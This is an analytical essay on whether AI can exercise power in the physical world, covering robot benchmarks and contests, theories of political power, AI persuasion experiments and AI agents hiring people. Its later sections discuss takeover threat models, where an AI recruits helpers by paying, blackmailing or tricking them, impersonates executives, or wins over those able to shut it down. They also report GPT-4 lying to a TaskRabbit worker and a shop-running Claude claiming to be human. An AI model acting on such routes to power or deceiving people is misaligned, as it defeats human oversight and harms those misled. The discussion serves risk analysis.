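In December 2025, Physical Intelligence attempted Benjie Holson's household challenges, which are a better test than most demonstrations because the company didn't choose the tasks. The challenges have five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. Rodney Brooks, who works with Holson at the warehouse-robot company Robust.AI, says in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025) that any eight-year-old can do all fifteen tasks.

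Physical Intelligence claimed gold in three of the events and silver in the other two. For most tasks it needed less than nine hours of new data. It missed gold in two events because of its hardware. The robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which the rules don't allow.

This is impressive for a list that Holson had published only a few months earlier, and the company says it wasn't trying for the highest possible success rate. But a robot that completes each chore 52% of the time is a long way from useful, since it would complete four in a row only about 7% of the time. The robots got 72% of the way through a task on average, so a viewer who watched most of an attempt would overestimate them. The company also ran the test itself, changed some of Holson's tasks slightly, and didn't say how many attempts its averages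 were based on.

### Tests that developers do not control

In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators chose the tasks instead of the policies' developers. People at seven universities tested seven policies on the same type of robot arm, with a two-fingered gripper. For each comparison, a central server picked two policies without revealing which they were. An evaluator then arranged any scene they liked, wrote an instruction, and ran both policies from nearly the same starting conditions. The evaluator scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and said which was better and why. The evaluators made 612 such comparisons. To check the method, they also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 attempts.

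The simplest way to turn the comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ. The probability that evaluators prefer policy A to policy B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Two policies of equal ability each win half the time. If one policy's ability is higher by 1, it wins 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, it wins 88% of the time. These figures ignore the difficulty of the task. If a task is so easy that both policies complete it, or so hard that neither makes progress, the result is weak evidence of ability. Atreya and colleagues therefore also estimated difficulty from the same comparisons. Their ranking matched the full set of scores more closely than the ranking from a conventional test, in which each policy made 44 attempts at 17 fixed tasks.

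RoboArena is a shared test but not a fully independent one. Two of its senior researchers, Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn, co-founded Physical Intelligence, and some of the policies build on the company's π0 model. The blind comparisons are a reasonable safeguard against favouritism. A more serious limitation is that a ranking only shows which policies perform better than others, so the best of the seven could still be unreliable.

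Researchers earn tests of their own policy on RoboArena by evaluating other people's. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that RoboArena's success later attracted some teams that volunteered as evaluators but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. RoboArena's leaderboard now marks policies that have had few tests. The same article finds that no policy leads on every leaderboard and that most of the tasks involve only picking things up and putting them somewhere else.

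Simulated tests are easier to repeat, so they can include many more attempts. In one set of 420 trials on a leaderboard run by NVIDIA, π0, which folded shirts almost perfectly in its developers' own test, succeeded 27 times, or 6.4%. The comparison is unfair to π0 in some ways, because it dates from 2024, newer models rank above it, and simulated images differ from the ones it learned from. However, NVIDIA reports that its rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, which consisted of fifty long household tasks in simulation, the winning team scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished tasks.

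Researchers are developing better tests. *RoboDojo* (2026) combines 42 simulated tasks with 18 real ones to check whether success in simulation carries over to physical robots.

### The World Humanoid Robot Games

The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, tested robots in public, where nobody could edit out the failures. AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026) reports that more than 2,000 humanoids took part. According to *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the robot record for 100 metres fell from 21.50 seconds in 2025 to 8.64, below Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. The robot record for 1,500 metres fell from over six and a half minutes to under two and a half.

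Other results were less impressive. The Straits Times' *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* describes robot sprinters that had trouble braking and slammed into a thick mat beyond the finish line. Only one team completed the relay and reached the final. Global Times' *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* reports that some robots in the fighting events got back up after a fall, failed to find their opponent and wandered out of the arena.

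The organizers had also added 21 contests based on jobs. Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026) describes the household event, which 38 teams entered. Each robot had to tidy a living room for up to 75 points, fold clothes for up to 100, and wash and hang laundry for up to 125. At some point a voice told it to stop, bring in a parcel and then resume. Judges deducted points for collisions and dropped items. If a person intervened at any point, the whole run counted as remote control and earned half the points. A flawless remote-controlled run therefore earned 150 points, and an autonomous robot could beat it by earning just over half of the 300 available.

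These rules are an improvement on a company video because they expose and penalize teleoperation. But they still allowed a lot of help and error. Huawei, a partner of the Games, said that more than 40% of events required full autonomy, but many others did not. In the restaurant contest, a robot had to set a microwave timer to five minutes and lost points only if it was off by more than a minute, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026).

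A Beijing official told Xinhua that performance in the contests "provides evidence of commercial viability". The evidence is limited, because a medal shows that a robot did well on one day with its builders nearby, whereas a hotel needs its beds made every day. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reported that the robots struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails.

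It makes sense that sprinting improved first. In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, Fung (2026), a roboticist at Cardiff Metropolitan University, observes that a running track is predictable and the finish line doesn't change shape. A shirt, however, may be inside out or tangled with a towel, and picking up one corner moves the rest. Fung writes that no robot can yet reliably do the whole laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing. The table tennis event suggests that robots can sometimes succeed when not everything is predictable. Twelve teams had less than three months to prepare identical humanoids, which played without remote control or preset movements and had about 0.3 seconds to see the ball, decide and swing.

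### Robots at work

Companies have put some robots to work for months at a time, which is much stronger evidence of reliability than a contest, but most of the numbers come from the companies themselves.

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoids, reported in November 2025 that its robots had worked for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina. They moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts from a rack to a welding fixture. Figure's goals were to place more than 99% of the parts correctly in each shift and to need no interventions. A 99% success rate would still mean about 900 misplaced parts. But 90,000 repetitions of one task are much better evidence of reliability than a few dozen demonstrations.

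In the same month, Agility Robotics announced that its humanoid Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic totes at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. Digit works in an area that people stay out of. Figure's and Agility's robots both had one narrow job in a building where managers can control almost everything. This is a sensible way to sell a robot, but a humanoid that only moves totes competes with conveyor belts and wheeled machines, and its human shape gives it little advantage.

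Amazon uses far more robots than either company, over a million by mid-2025, but most of them carry shelves or packages around areas designed for them. Its Vulcan robot has the harder task of pushing items into crowded fabric bins, which it does using force sensors. Amazon said in May 2025 that Vulcan could handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses and would ask a person to deal with the rest. This works well because the robot doesn't have to handle every item as long as it can recognize the ones it can't, but it means the warehouse still needs people.

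Homes are harder because nobody can rearrange them around the robot. When the company 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 household humanoid NEO in October 2025, a Wall Street Journal reporter watched it take five minutes to put three things in a dishwasher, with a person steering it the whole time. 1X planned to let its staff take over remotely, with the owner's permission, for chores the robot had not learned. In January 2026, Elon Musk told investors that Tesla's factories were not yet using its Optimus humanoid in a material way, though he had predicted that it would do useful factory work much earlier.

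Chinese companies have probably tried robots in more kinds of service work than anyone else. Global Times' *From hotels to homes, China's service robots move beyond showrooms* (2026) describes a Shangri-La hotel in Shanghai that has eight robots from Keenon. The humanoid among them greets guests and hands out gifts, while single-purpose machines do the deliveries and cleaning. Simple AI was still testing its robot at a hotel in Beijing. X Square Robot sends a robot and a human cleaner to clean homes together, and had received several hundred bookings since March. The service has paying customers, but the number of bookings doesn't measure how much of the cleaning the robot did.

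Robots generally do useful work if the job is narrow, the building suits them, or a person is available to take over. In AIhub's *Are humanoids the future of embodied AI?* (2026), Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, said that humanoids that could simply replace a person are "absolutely not" here today. He also noted progress at RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition, where humanoids now fall less often and can play without a person following each one.

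### What Waymo needed

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to turn a good demonstration into a service. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. One of its first goals was to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without the person at the wheel having to take over, and the engineers managed this in 2010. In 2015, a blind man named Steve Mahan rode alone through Austin in one of the project's cars, which had no steering wheel. Waymo did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until October 2020, a decade after the ten successful drives, and then only in part of the Phoenix area.

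Much of that decade went into rare failures, and this progress is visible because California made companies report how often test drivers had to take over. Google's first report, which ran to November 2015, listed 341 such events in about 424,000 miles, or one every 1,244 miles. In 2020 Waymo reported 21 in about 629,000 miles, or one every 29,945. The intervention rate had fallen by a factor of 24 in about five years. (The figures are only a rough guide, because the companies decided which events counted and where to drive.)

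Waymo also needed detailed maps, several kinds of sensor on every car, and more than 20 million miles of practice on public roads before it opened the service. It started in a small area with wide streets and good weather, then expanded city by city. People still monitor the cars remotely and occasionally send them instructions. Brooks points out that people once took "self-driving" to mean that a car needed no human control once it had a destination. The term now describes cars with nobody in the driver's seat, even if they get this remote help.

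Household robots could take more or less time than this. Driving is easier than housework in one important respect, because a car has to avoid objects rather than handle them. A car also has only a few controls, and factories were already producing reliable cars. On the other hand, a driving error can kill someone, so Waymo had to become more reliable than a towel-folding robot needs to be. Robot developers today can also start with large pretrained models, which didn't exist in 2009.

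### Whether robots need a sense of touch

Brooks argues in his 2025 essay that more practice of the current kind won't be enough, because robots are learning from the wrong data. He cites videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. When she tries again with her fingertips anaesthetized, she can still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles, but she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger.

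Brooks argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models learned from data that people had already processed, so their success doesn't show that a neural network can learn almost anything from enough raw data, as enthusiasts often claim. Engineers had already learned to record and transmit sound and pictures in a form that people could understand, and writing does the same for language. In each case, people had worked out which parts of the signal mattered before any network was trained. Nobody has an equivalent technology for recording touch and playing it back.

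This is a good reason to expect progress on touch to be slow, but it doesn't show that robots need touch for most tasks. A person who suddenly loses feeling has always relied on it, while a robot could learn from the start to use other signals. A reader made a similar objection in the comments on the essay, citing a woman who was born without a sense of touch and holds down a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity was very different from other people's and well short of what factory work requires. He is probably right, but in saying so he concedes that a great deal of everyday life is possible without touch.

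Physical Intelligence's results count against the strongest form of Brooks's argument. He endorsed Holson's list of the limitations of robots that learn from demonstrations, which included no sense of touch, little control of individual fingers and a precision of roughly 1 to 3 cm. Three months later, a Physical Intelligence robot with a simple gripper was turning a key in a lock. It did not do so dependably, possibly because it needed a better sense of touch.

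The roboticists interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) emphasized force more. A robot writing on a whiteboard has to press gently against the board while moving precisely along it. Engineers have been able to do this for over forty years by programming the arm to behave as if it were attached to a spring that is soft in one direction and stiff in another, but their method requires detailed knowledge of the robot and the task. Learned policies are more general, but most output only positions. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT explains that a robot can get around this by moving slowly, much as a careful driver could nudge a chair into place with a car. This is partly why Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas is so slow when it handles car parts, even though it dances gracefully.

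Roboticists disagree about the remedy. Frank Park, who co-wrote a standard robotics textbook, thinks the vision-language-action approach is "doomed to fail". Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, says her team has been surprised by how far it can go without other sensing, but she expects that position data alone won't be enough. Russ Tedrake of MIT blames the software, because existing robots are "incredibly capable" when a person teleoperates them. His argument is persuasive for tasks that people can already do by teleoperation, like moving the chess king, but it doesn't apply to tasks that teleoperators also fail at.

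Newman's list is longer and covers more than hands. A household robot must also pick out objects in a cluttered room, change its plan when a bolt sticks or a child runs into the kitchen, and know where a particular family keeps things. He also reports that some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into a robotic fingertip, but that none of these sensors can withstand heavy use. Demonstrations rarely reveal how durable a hand is, but an AI would depend more on people if its robots' hands wore out in a few weeks.

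### Stairs, falls and forecasts

Robots have set sprint records, but walking is not a fully solved problem. When Quanta Magazine asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, whether their companies' humanoids could handle any staircase or doorway, Hurst said "Not reliably," and Kuindersma said he didn't think the problem was totally solved.

Robots that fall are also dangerous to anyone nearby. If engineers double a robot's height and keep its proportions, its mass increases eightfold, and Brooks calculates that it needs eight times as much energy to move in the same way. The top of the robot also falls twice as far, so the energy of the fall is sixteen times as great. Videos of small humanoids moving safely among people are therefore poor evidence that full-sized ones are safe, and Brooks advises staying at least 3 metres away from a full-sized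 humanoid when it walks. Wheeled robots avoid much of this danger but can't climb stairs. Brooks's company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but the physics is correct.

A commenter who appears to work for Agility replied that factories normally separate robots from people, and that a robot safe enough to leave its enclosure was, by a conservative estimate, 24 months away. Brooks told him not to expect one that soon.

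Their forecasts for dexterity are just as far apart. Scientific American quotes Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who said in March 2025 that useful humanoids were "a few-years-away problem". It also quotes Brooks, who wrote six months later that even a minimally dexterous humanoid was more than ten years from profitable use. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, as saying that three years ago he would not have expected robots in daily life in his lifetime, two years ago he would have said ten years, and now he thinks five to ten. Huang's company sells chips to robot developers and Tan works for one, so both have a commercial reason to be optimistic.

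Physical Intelligence's robots failed 48% of the time on Holson's chores. To fail only once in a thousand attempts, they would have to halve their failure rate about nine times. That would take until about 2034 at one halving a year, in line with Tan's estimate, or until 2030 at one every six months. The company's RECAP method halved the failure rate on one difficult task in a single step, but later halvings may be harder because rarer failures provide fewer examples to learn from. Waymo managed between four and five halvings in the five years covered by its reports to California. Robot makers don't have to file such reports, so outsiders have little evidence of how fast robots at work are improving.

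## Does power require bodily action, or are command and communication enough?

As long as robots need a person nearby to rescue them, an AI would usually have to get people to move things for it. Presidents, generals and company directors already work this way. They speak, write, sign and pay, and other people build the roads and drive the trucks. An AI that can produce words and handle money may therefore be able to exercise power without a body.

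### The leader analogy

*Memetic Judo #2*, a forum post on AI risk, credits the writer Karl von Wendt with a one-line version of the argument: if an AI couldn't significantly change the world without a body, neither could a human dictator, who can't invade another country on his own.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a fuller case in *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six tasks at which a machine might greatly exceed people: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economically productive work. Skill at strategy would help it reach distant goals against intelligent opponents. Social skill would let it recruit supporters and persuade governments, and productive work would earn money to buy influence and services. None of these three requires a body. Bostrom accepted that the AI would eventually need a way to act on the physical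 world, but he thought that one pliable accomplice would probably be enough until it could build machines of its own. In *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group on this part of the book, one participant suggested that an AI with plenty of money could probably get AI researchers to help it using only ordinary human social skill.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue similarly in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's online supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, says an AI could get people's help by paying, blackmailing, tricking or asking them, and compares the AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. This comparison is better than the one with a dictator, because a prisoner has no official position and the state is trying to stop him. But a crime boss usually built his organization before he went to prison. His lieutenants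 know him and expect someone outside to punish them if they disobey.

Bostrom's accomplice also differs from a dictator's army in being needed only briefly, because the AI then invents technology that replaces human workers. His main example involves molecular nanotechnology, tiny machines that build other machines, and nobody has built anything like them. Without such technology, an AI would need a great many people to work for it for years, and it would have to give them a reason to.

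### Why people obey

The leader analogy is right that power doesn't depend on the leader's muscles, but the leader's words aren't the source of the power either. If a general retires on Friday and repeats an earlier order on Monday, nobody will carry it out.

In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt defined power as the ability of people to act together, so it belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group holds together. A leader is "in power" when enough people have empowered him to act in their name. In Romania in 1989, for example, Nicolae Ceaușescu had ruled for 24 years when a crowd in Bucharest began to jeer during one of his speeches. The army changed sides the next day, although he still held his title and could still give orders, and soldiers executed him three days later.

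Arendt thought that even a ruler who governs by torture depends on supporters, since he needs secret police and informers. The one exception she allowed was robot soldiers, which would replace human ones and might let one man destroy anyone he pleased by pushing a button. If she is right, the sensorimotor gap protects people from rulers as well as from machines, because without capable robots, anyone who wants to use violence on a large scale needs some people on their side.

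Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues put more weight on self-interest in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Their *selectorate theory* divides a country into the people who have some say in choosing the leader (the selectorate, of size S) and the smaller group whose support the leader actually needs (the winning coalition, of size W). In a simplified version, a leader with a budget R shares it equally among the coalition:

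- Each member receives R/W a year as long as the leader survives.
- A challenger can offer the same amount for help in taking over, but may then choose a new coalition. If the choice is random, each supporter has a W/S chance of a place in it.
- The expected yearly payment under the challenger is therefore R/W × W/S, or R/S.

Suppose the selectorate has 10,000 people, the coalition has 100 and the budget is $10 million. A loyal member gets $100,000 a year, but a member who backs the challenger can expect only $1,000 a year after the challenger's first payment. Members may therefore support a leader they neither admire nor believe.

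This theory makes it easier to imagine an AI with loyal followers, since the AI would only need to pay them. But the followers must also expect the payments to continue, which is difficult if the company running the AI can switch it off or close its accounts. The people able to do this would effectively belong to the AI's winning coalition, even if they did not see themselves that way. There may be few of them, which would make them cheap to win over, but any one of them might be able to stop the payments.

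### What an AI could acquire or imitate

Money is probably the easiest source of a leader's power for an AI to acquire. An AI could earn or steal it, although it would generally need a person or company to hold a bank account. It could pay people for separate tasks without having any broader authority.

An AI can also gain a following by being useful or pleasant. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter people, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that the model hadn't been trying to recruit supporters. But protesting took little effort or risk, and the decision remained with OpenAI. The episode is good evidence that people become attached to chatbots, but weak evidence that they would take risks for one.

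The same page mentions a language model whose false announcement brought hundreds of people to a Halloween parade that didn't exist. They weren't obeying the model, and most would presumably have stayed home if they had known where the announcement came from. An AI can evidently get a crowd to gather by changing what people believe is happening, though getting the same people to come back the next week would be harder.

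Authority can also be imitated. In early 2024, fraudsters held a video call with an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup, using AI-generated likenesses of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee sent them about $25 million. An order works if the recipient believes it comes from the right person. The deception usually stops working once somebody checks, so an AI that wanted to run a company for years by impersonating its executives would have to keep them from finding out.

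Legal backing and enforcement are much harder for an AI to acquire. A chief executive can dismiss an employee who refuses an instruction, and courts and police will support the company if the employee won't leave the building. An AI has no legal standing to ask for this help itself, but it could get it by acting in the name of a company or government.

An AI may also have an advantage over a human leader. Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that leaders are powerful because many people trust them or accept their authority, and that exceptional intelligence matters less. One reader replied that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and share what it learns. Bostrom had made a related point about conspiracies, whose members must worry that others in the group will betray them. An AI that acted as a single agent wouldn't have this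 problem. If the copies shared the same goals, they could replace the loyal analysts, planners and negotiators that a human leader needs. But copying itself wouldn't add to what the AI can do physically, so it would still need people for most physical work.

### What happens when AI tries to persuade people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether AI can persuade people in conversation. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had almost 19,000 text conversations with either a person or one of several leading AI models, without being told which.

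In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their ratings, compared with a non-political chat with an AI.

| Persuader | Number of people | Preparation | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
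| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI models | | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but their improvement afterwards wasn't statistically significant. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

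The AI won mainly by writing more. Its average message had 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore slowed some of the models down and limited their messages to about the debaters' length. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters then fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

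This makes the AI look less like a leader than the headline result suggests. Because captains have authority, they can say "hold the bridge" and expect soldiers to do it without hearing a list of supporting claims. The AI was no better than a good debater when its messages were short.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking to a canvasser or an AI, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, they increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

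### From a changed opinion to an obeyed order

Most of the effect on opinions didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate follow-up after about four and a half months, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

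Obedience has to last, since an employer who had to persuade the staff again every few months would find it hard to run a business. It also means doing a particular thing when told to, often when it is boring, costly or dangerous, and sometimes when others are urging refusal. The participants in the experiments had volunteered for a paid survey, nobody argued the other side during their conversations, and they could lose at most £1. The experiments therefore don't measure how readily an AI could get someone to risk losing a job or going to prison.

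These results do count against one reason for dismissing AI persuasion. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own self-interest, because they thought human performance was already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that there was no reason to put the limit at the human level. In text conversations about policy, at least, trained people turned out to be well below it. The donation result is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, but giving a few pence to a children's charity barely goes against the giver's self-interest.

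An AI might also make up for the short-lived effects of persuasion by talking to people repeatedly. A president can't hold a private conversation with every citizen, whereas hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or whether people would get used to them. The paper also suggests that for mass persuasion, reaching people may matter more than being persuasive, and an AI still has to get past spam filters, identity checks and people's lack of interest.

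The AI in these experiments also did not choose its side, since the researchers told it what to argue for. They warn that influence could go to whoever can afford the best models or to the companies that decide which positions the models will defend. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, and any votes won this way add to the candidate's power rather than the AI's.

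### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the leader analogy at an earlier step. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they write that AI's impact depends on power rather than intelligence, and they define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". A leader who can work out the right order has a capability, but has power only if people carry the order out. Similarly, a chess program that always finds the best move has power only over the game unless someone gives it more.

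Narayanan makes a related point about law in a presentation published by the World Bank. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. A higher exam score also doesn't give an AI a lawyer's licence, clients or right to address a court.

Patel uses Stalin to criticize the habit of equating intelligence with power. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, Stalin would have to count as the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel is right that physicists don't run the world, which shows that other things matter besides intelligence. But as another of his readers pointed out, intelligence still matters, since someone with an IQ of 70 would be unlikely to become president. Patel doesn't deny that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives. He argues that training models to write code is unlikely to make them good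 at gaining power, and he expects automated firms to outcompete others by ordinary commercial means.

The distinction between capability and power is therefore a good argument against the claim that a sufficiently clever AI would automatically be powerful. But it offers limited reassurance, because people can make a capable system powerful by deciding to rely on it.

### Authority that people hand over

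Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to happen slowly where mistakes are serious. Narayanan helped compile a list of about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old methods. One reason for caution was that a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

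The AI Futures Project thinks these examples come from unusually careful institutions and that the boldest users will determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without any decision by their hospital. In another survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US Defense Department had also signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. The project's argument mainly concerns AI companies, governments and armed forces, none of which would have to be tricked into using AI.

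However, these figures all measure use, and a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides what to prescribe. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) distinguished *formal authority*, the right to make a decision, from *real authority*, effective control over it. A busy manager who knows less than a subordinate will tend to approve whatever the subordinate recommends, so the subordinate has much of the real authority even though the manager keeps the formal authority. An AI could gain real authority in the same way, even if no law or contract mentions it.

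A disputed example from 2025 shows how difficult it is to detect an AI's influence on a decision. Journalists suspected that the Trump administration had taken its tariff formula from a chatbot, because several popular models suggested a similar method when asked. The government denied it but wouldn't explain who had calculated the tariffs. If the suspicion was correct, a model's answer helped set the taxes on a large share of world trade, even though the president held all the formal authority.

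Formal authority is rarer, and it can mean less than it seems to. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement, saying it would make government contracts free of corruption. But the official decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. Company law also limits formal authority in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, by requiring every director to be a natural person. A board could still let an AI set prices, choose suppliers or assign work, and employees would follow its instructions for the same reasons they follow any other manager's.

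The two sides are closer on this than they first appear, and disagree mostly about whether people would still be in charge after AI takes over much of the work and decision-making. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI, which implies that AI will do much of the work being controlled. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post that tries to clarify their view, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of the decisions that Tim Cook, Apple's longtime chief executive, now makes.

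Narayanan and Kapoor think organizations could keep control of an AI by auditing it, monitoring its actions and restricting its access to what each task requires. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are useful while AI is close to human ability but doubts that they would hold against a much more capable system. Even with today's systems, the controls depend on people who can recognize a bad decision and are willing to reverse it. A company that replaced its planners with a cheaper AI would keep the right to overrule it, but might have nobody left who knew when to do so.

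## Can an AI hire and direct people to do physical work?

A company that lets an AI plan its work also gives the AI workers to direct. Without that role, an AI would have to recruit people itself. It would need to find someone able to do the job, pay them, tell them what to do, check the result and fix whatever went wrong, and being persuasive would help with only some of this. AI systems have attempted all of these steps with real workers. They have been much better at hiring people than at managing them, and someone else has usually supplied the money and handled the legal requirements.

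### The TaskRabbit test

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs). When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. People have since retold the story as proof that an AI can hire and deceive someone.

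The test was part of a preliminary evaluation by the Alignment Research Center, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, the testers' own account, describes the help the model had. The researchers told it to hire someone to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit account and a debit card with $250, and one of them carried out its commands in a web browser. GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account about 15 minutes after his first message.

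GPT-4 then ran into another CAPTCHA and proposed giving it to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced this idea with a hint to ask the worker again. The worker solved the puzzle, but the CAPTCHA had timed out by the time GPT-4 submitted his last answer.

So the model could write a clear request and a plausible lie, but it needed help partway through and failed at the end. The job also took place entirely on a screen. Still, the worker did everything he was asked, even after he wondered who was asking.

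### From an office fridge to a shop

Later experiments gave AI models whole businesses to run. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began Project Vend with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents. A version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It had to choose the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Anthropic describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic later admitted that the model lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees goad it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. Wall Street Journal journalists who tried a similar machine persuaded it to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

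In a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and put another AI, Seymour Cash, in charge of the shopkeeper. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though it called the results mixed. Andon Labs handled the logistics, so the models still didn't have to manage employees.

On 1 April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco managed by a Claude-based agent called Luna. The lab gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to make a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handled hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants greeted customers and restocked the shelves. Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona.

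### Finding workers

News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna advertised on the job site Indeed and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes with the camera off. Luna turned down computer science and physics students because they had never worked in a shop. When one applicant pointed out that the camera was off, Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face.

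Luna hired two full-time workers, Fortune (2026) reports, and the agent at the café also advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. The mistakes included an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors, according to OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. But the shop opened with suitable staff, which a human manager would also have had to achieve.

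An AI can hire someone for a single errand without running a shop. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people directly through software. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* gives deliveries, photographs and attending events as examples of the work. RentAHuman soon claimed more than half a million registered workers.

The number of jobs that got done was evidently far smaller. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. The median price was $25, and the listings had drawn 50,953 applications, so plenty of people were willing to work for a stranger. But workers had filled only about 295 of the 12,049 places on offer. (The paper also describes the 295 as listings, which can't be right, because 168 of the 303 were still open.)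 Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those had no worker recorded.

About a third of the listings came through software channels, but a person may have been behind many of them. The heise online article *Rent a human* notes that humans also write requests on the site, and that some tasks are nonsense, probably meant to feed the hype.

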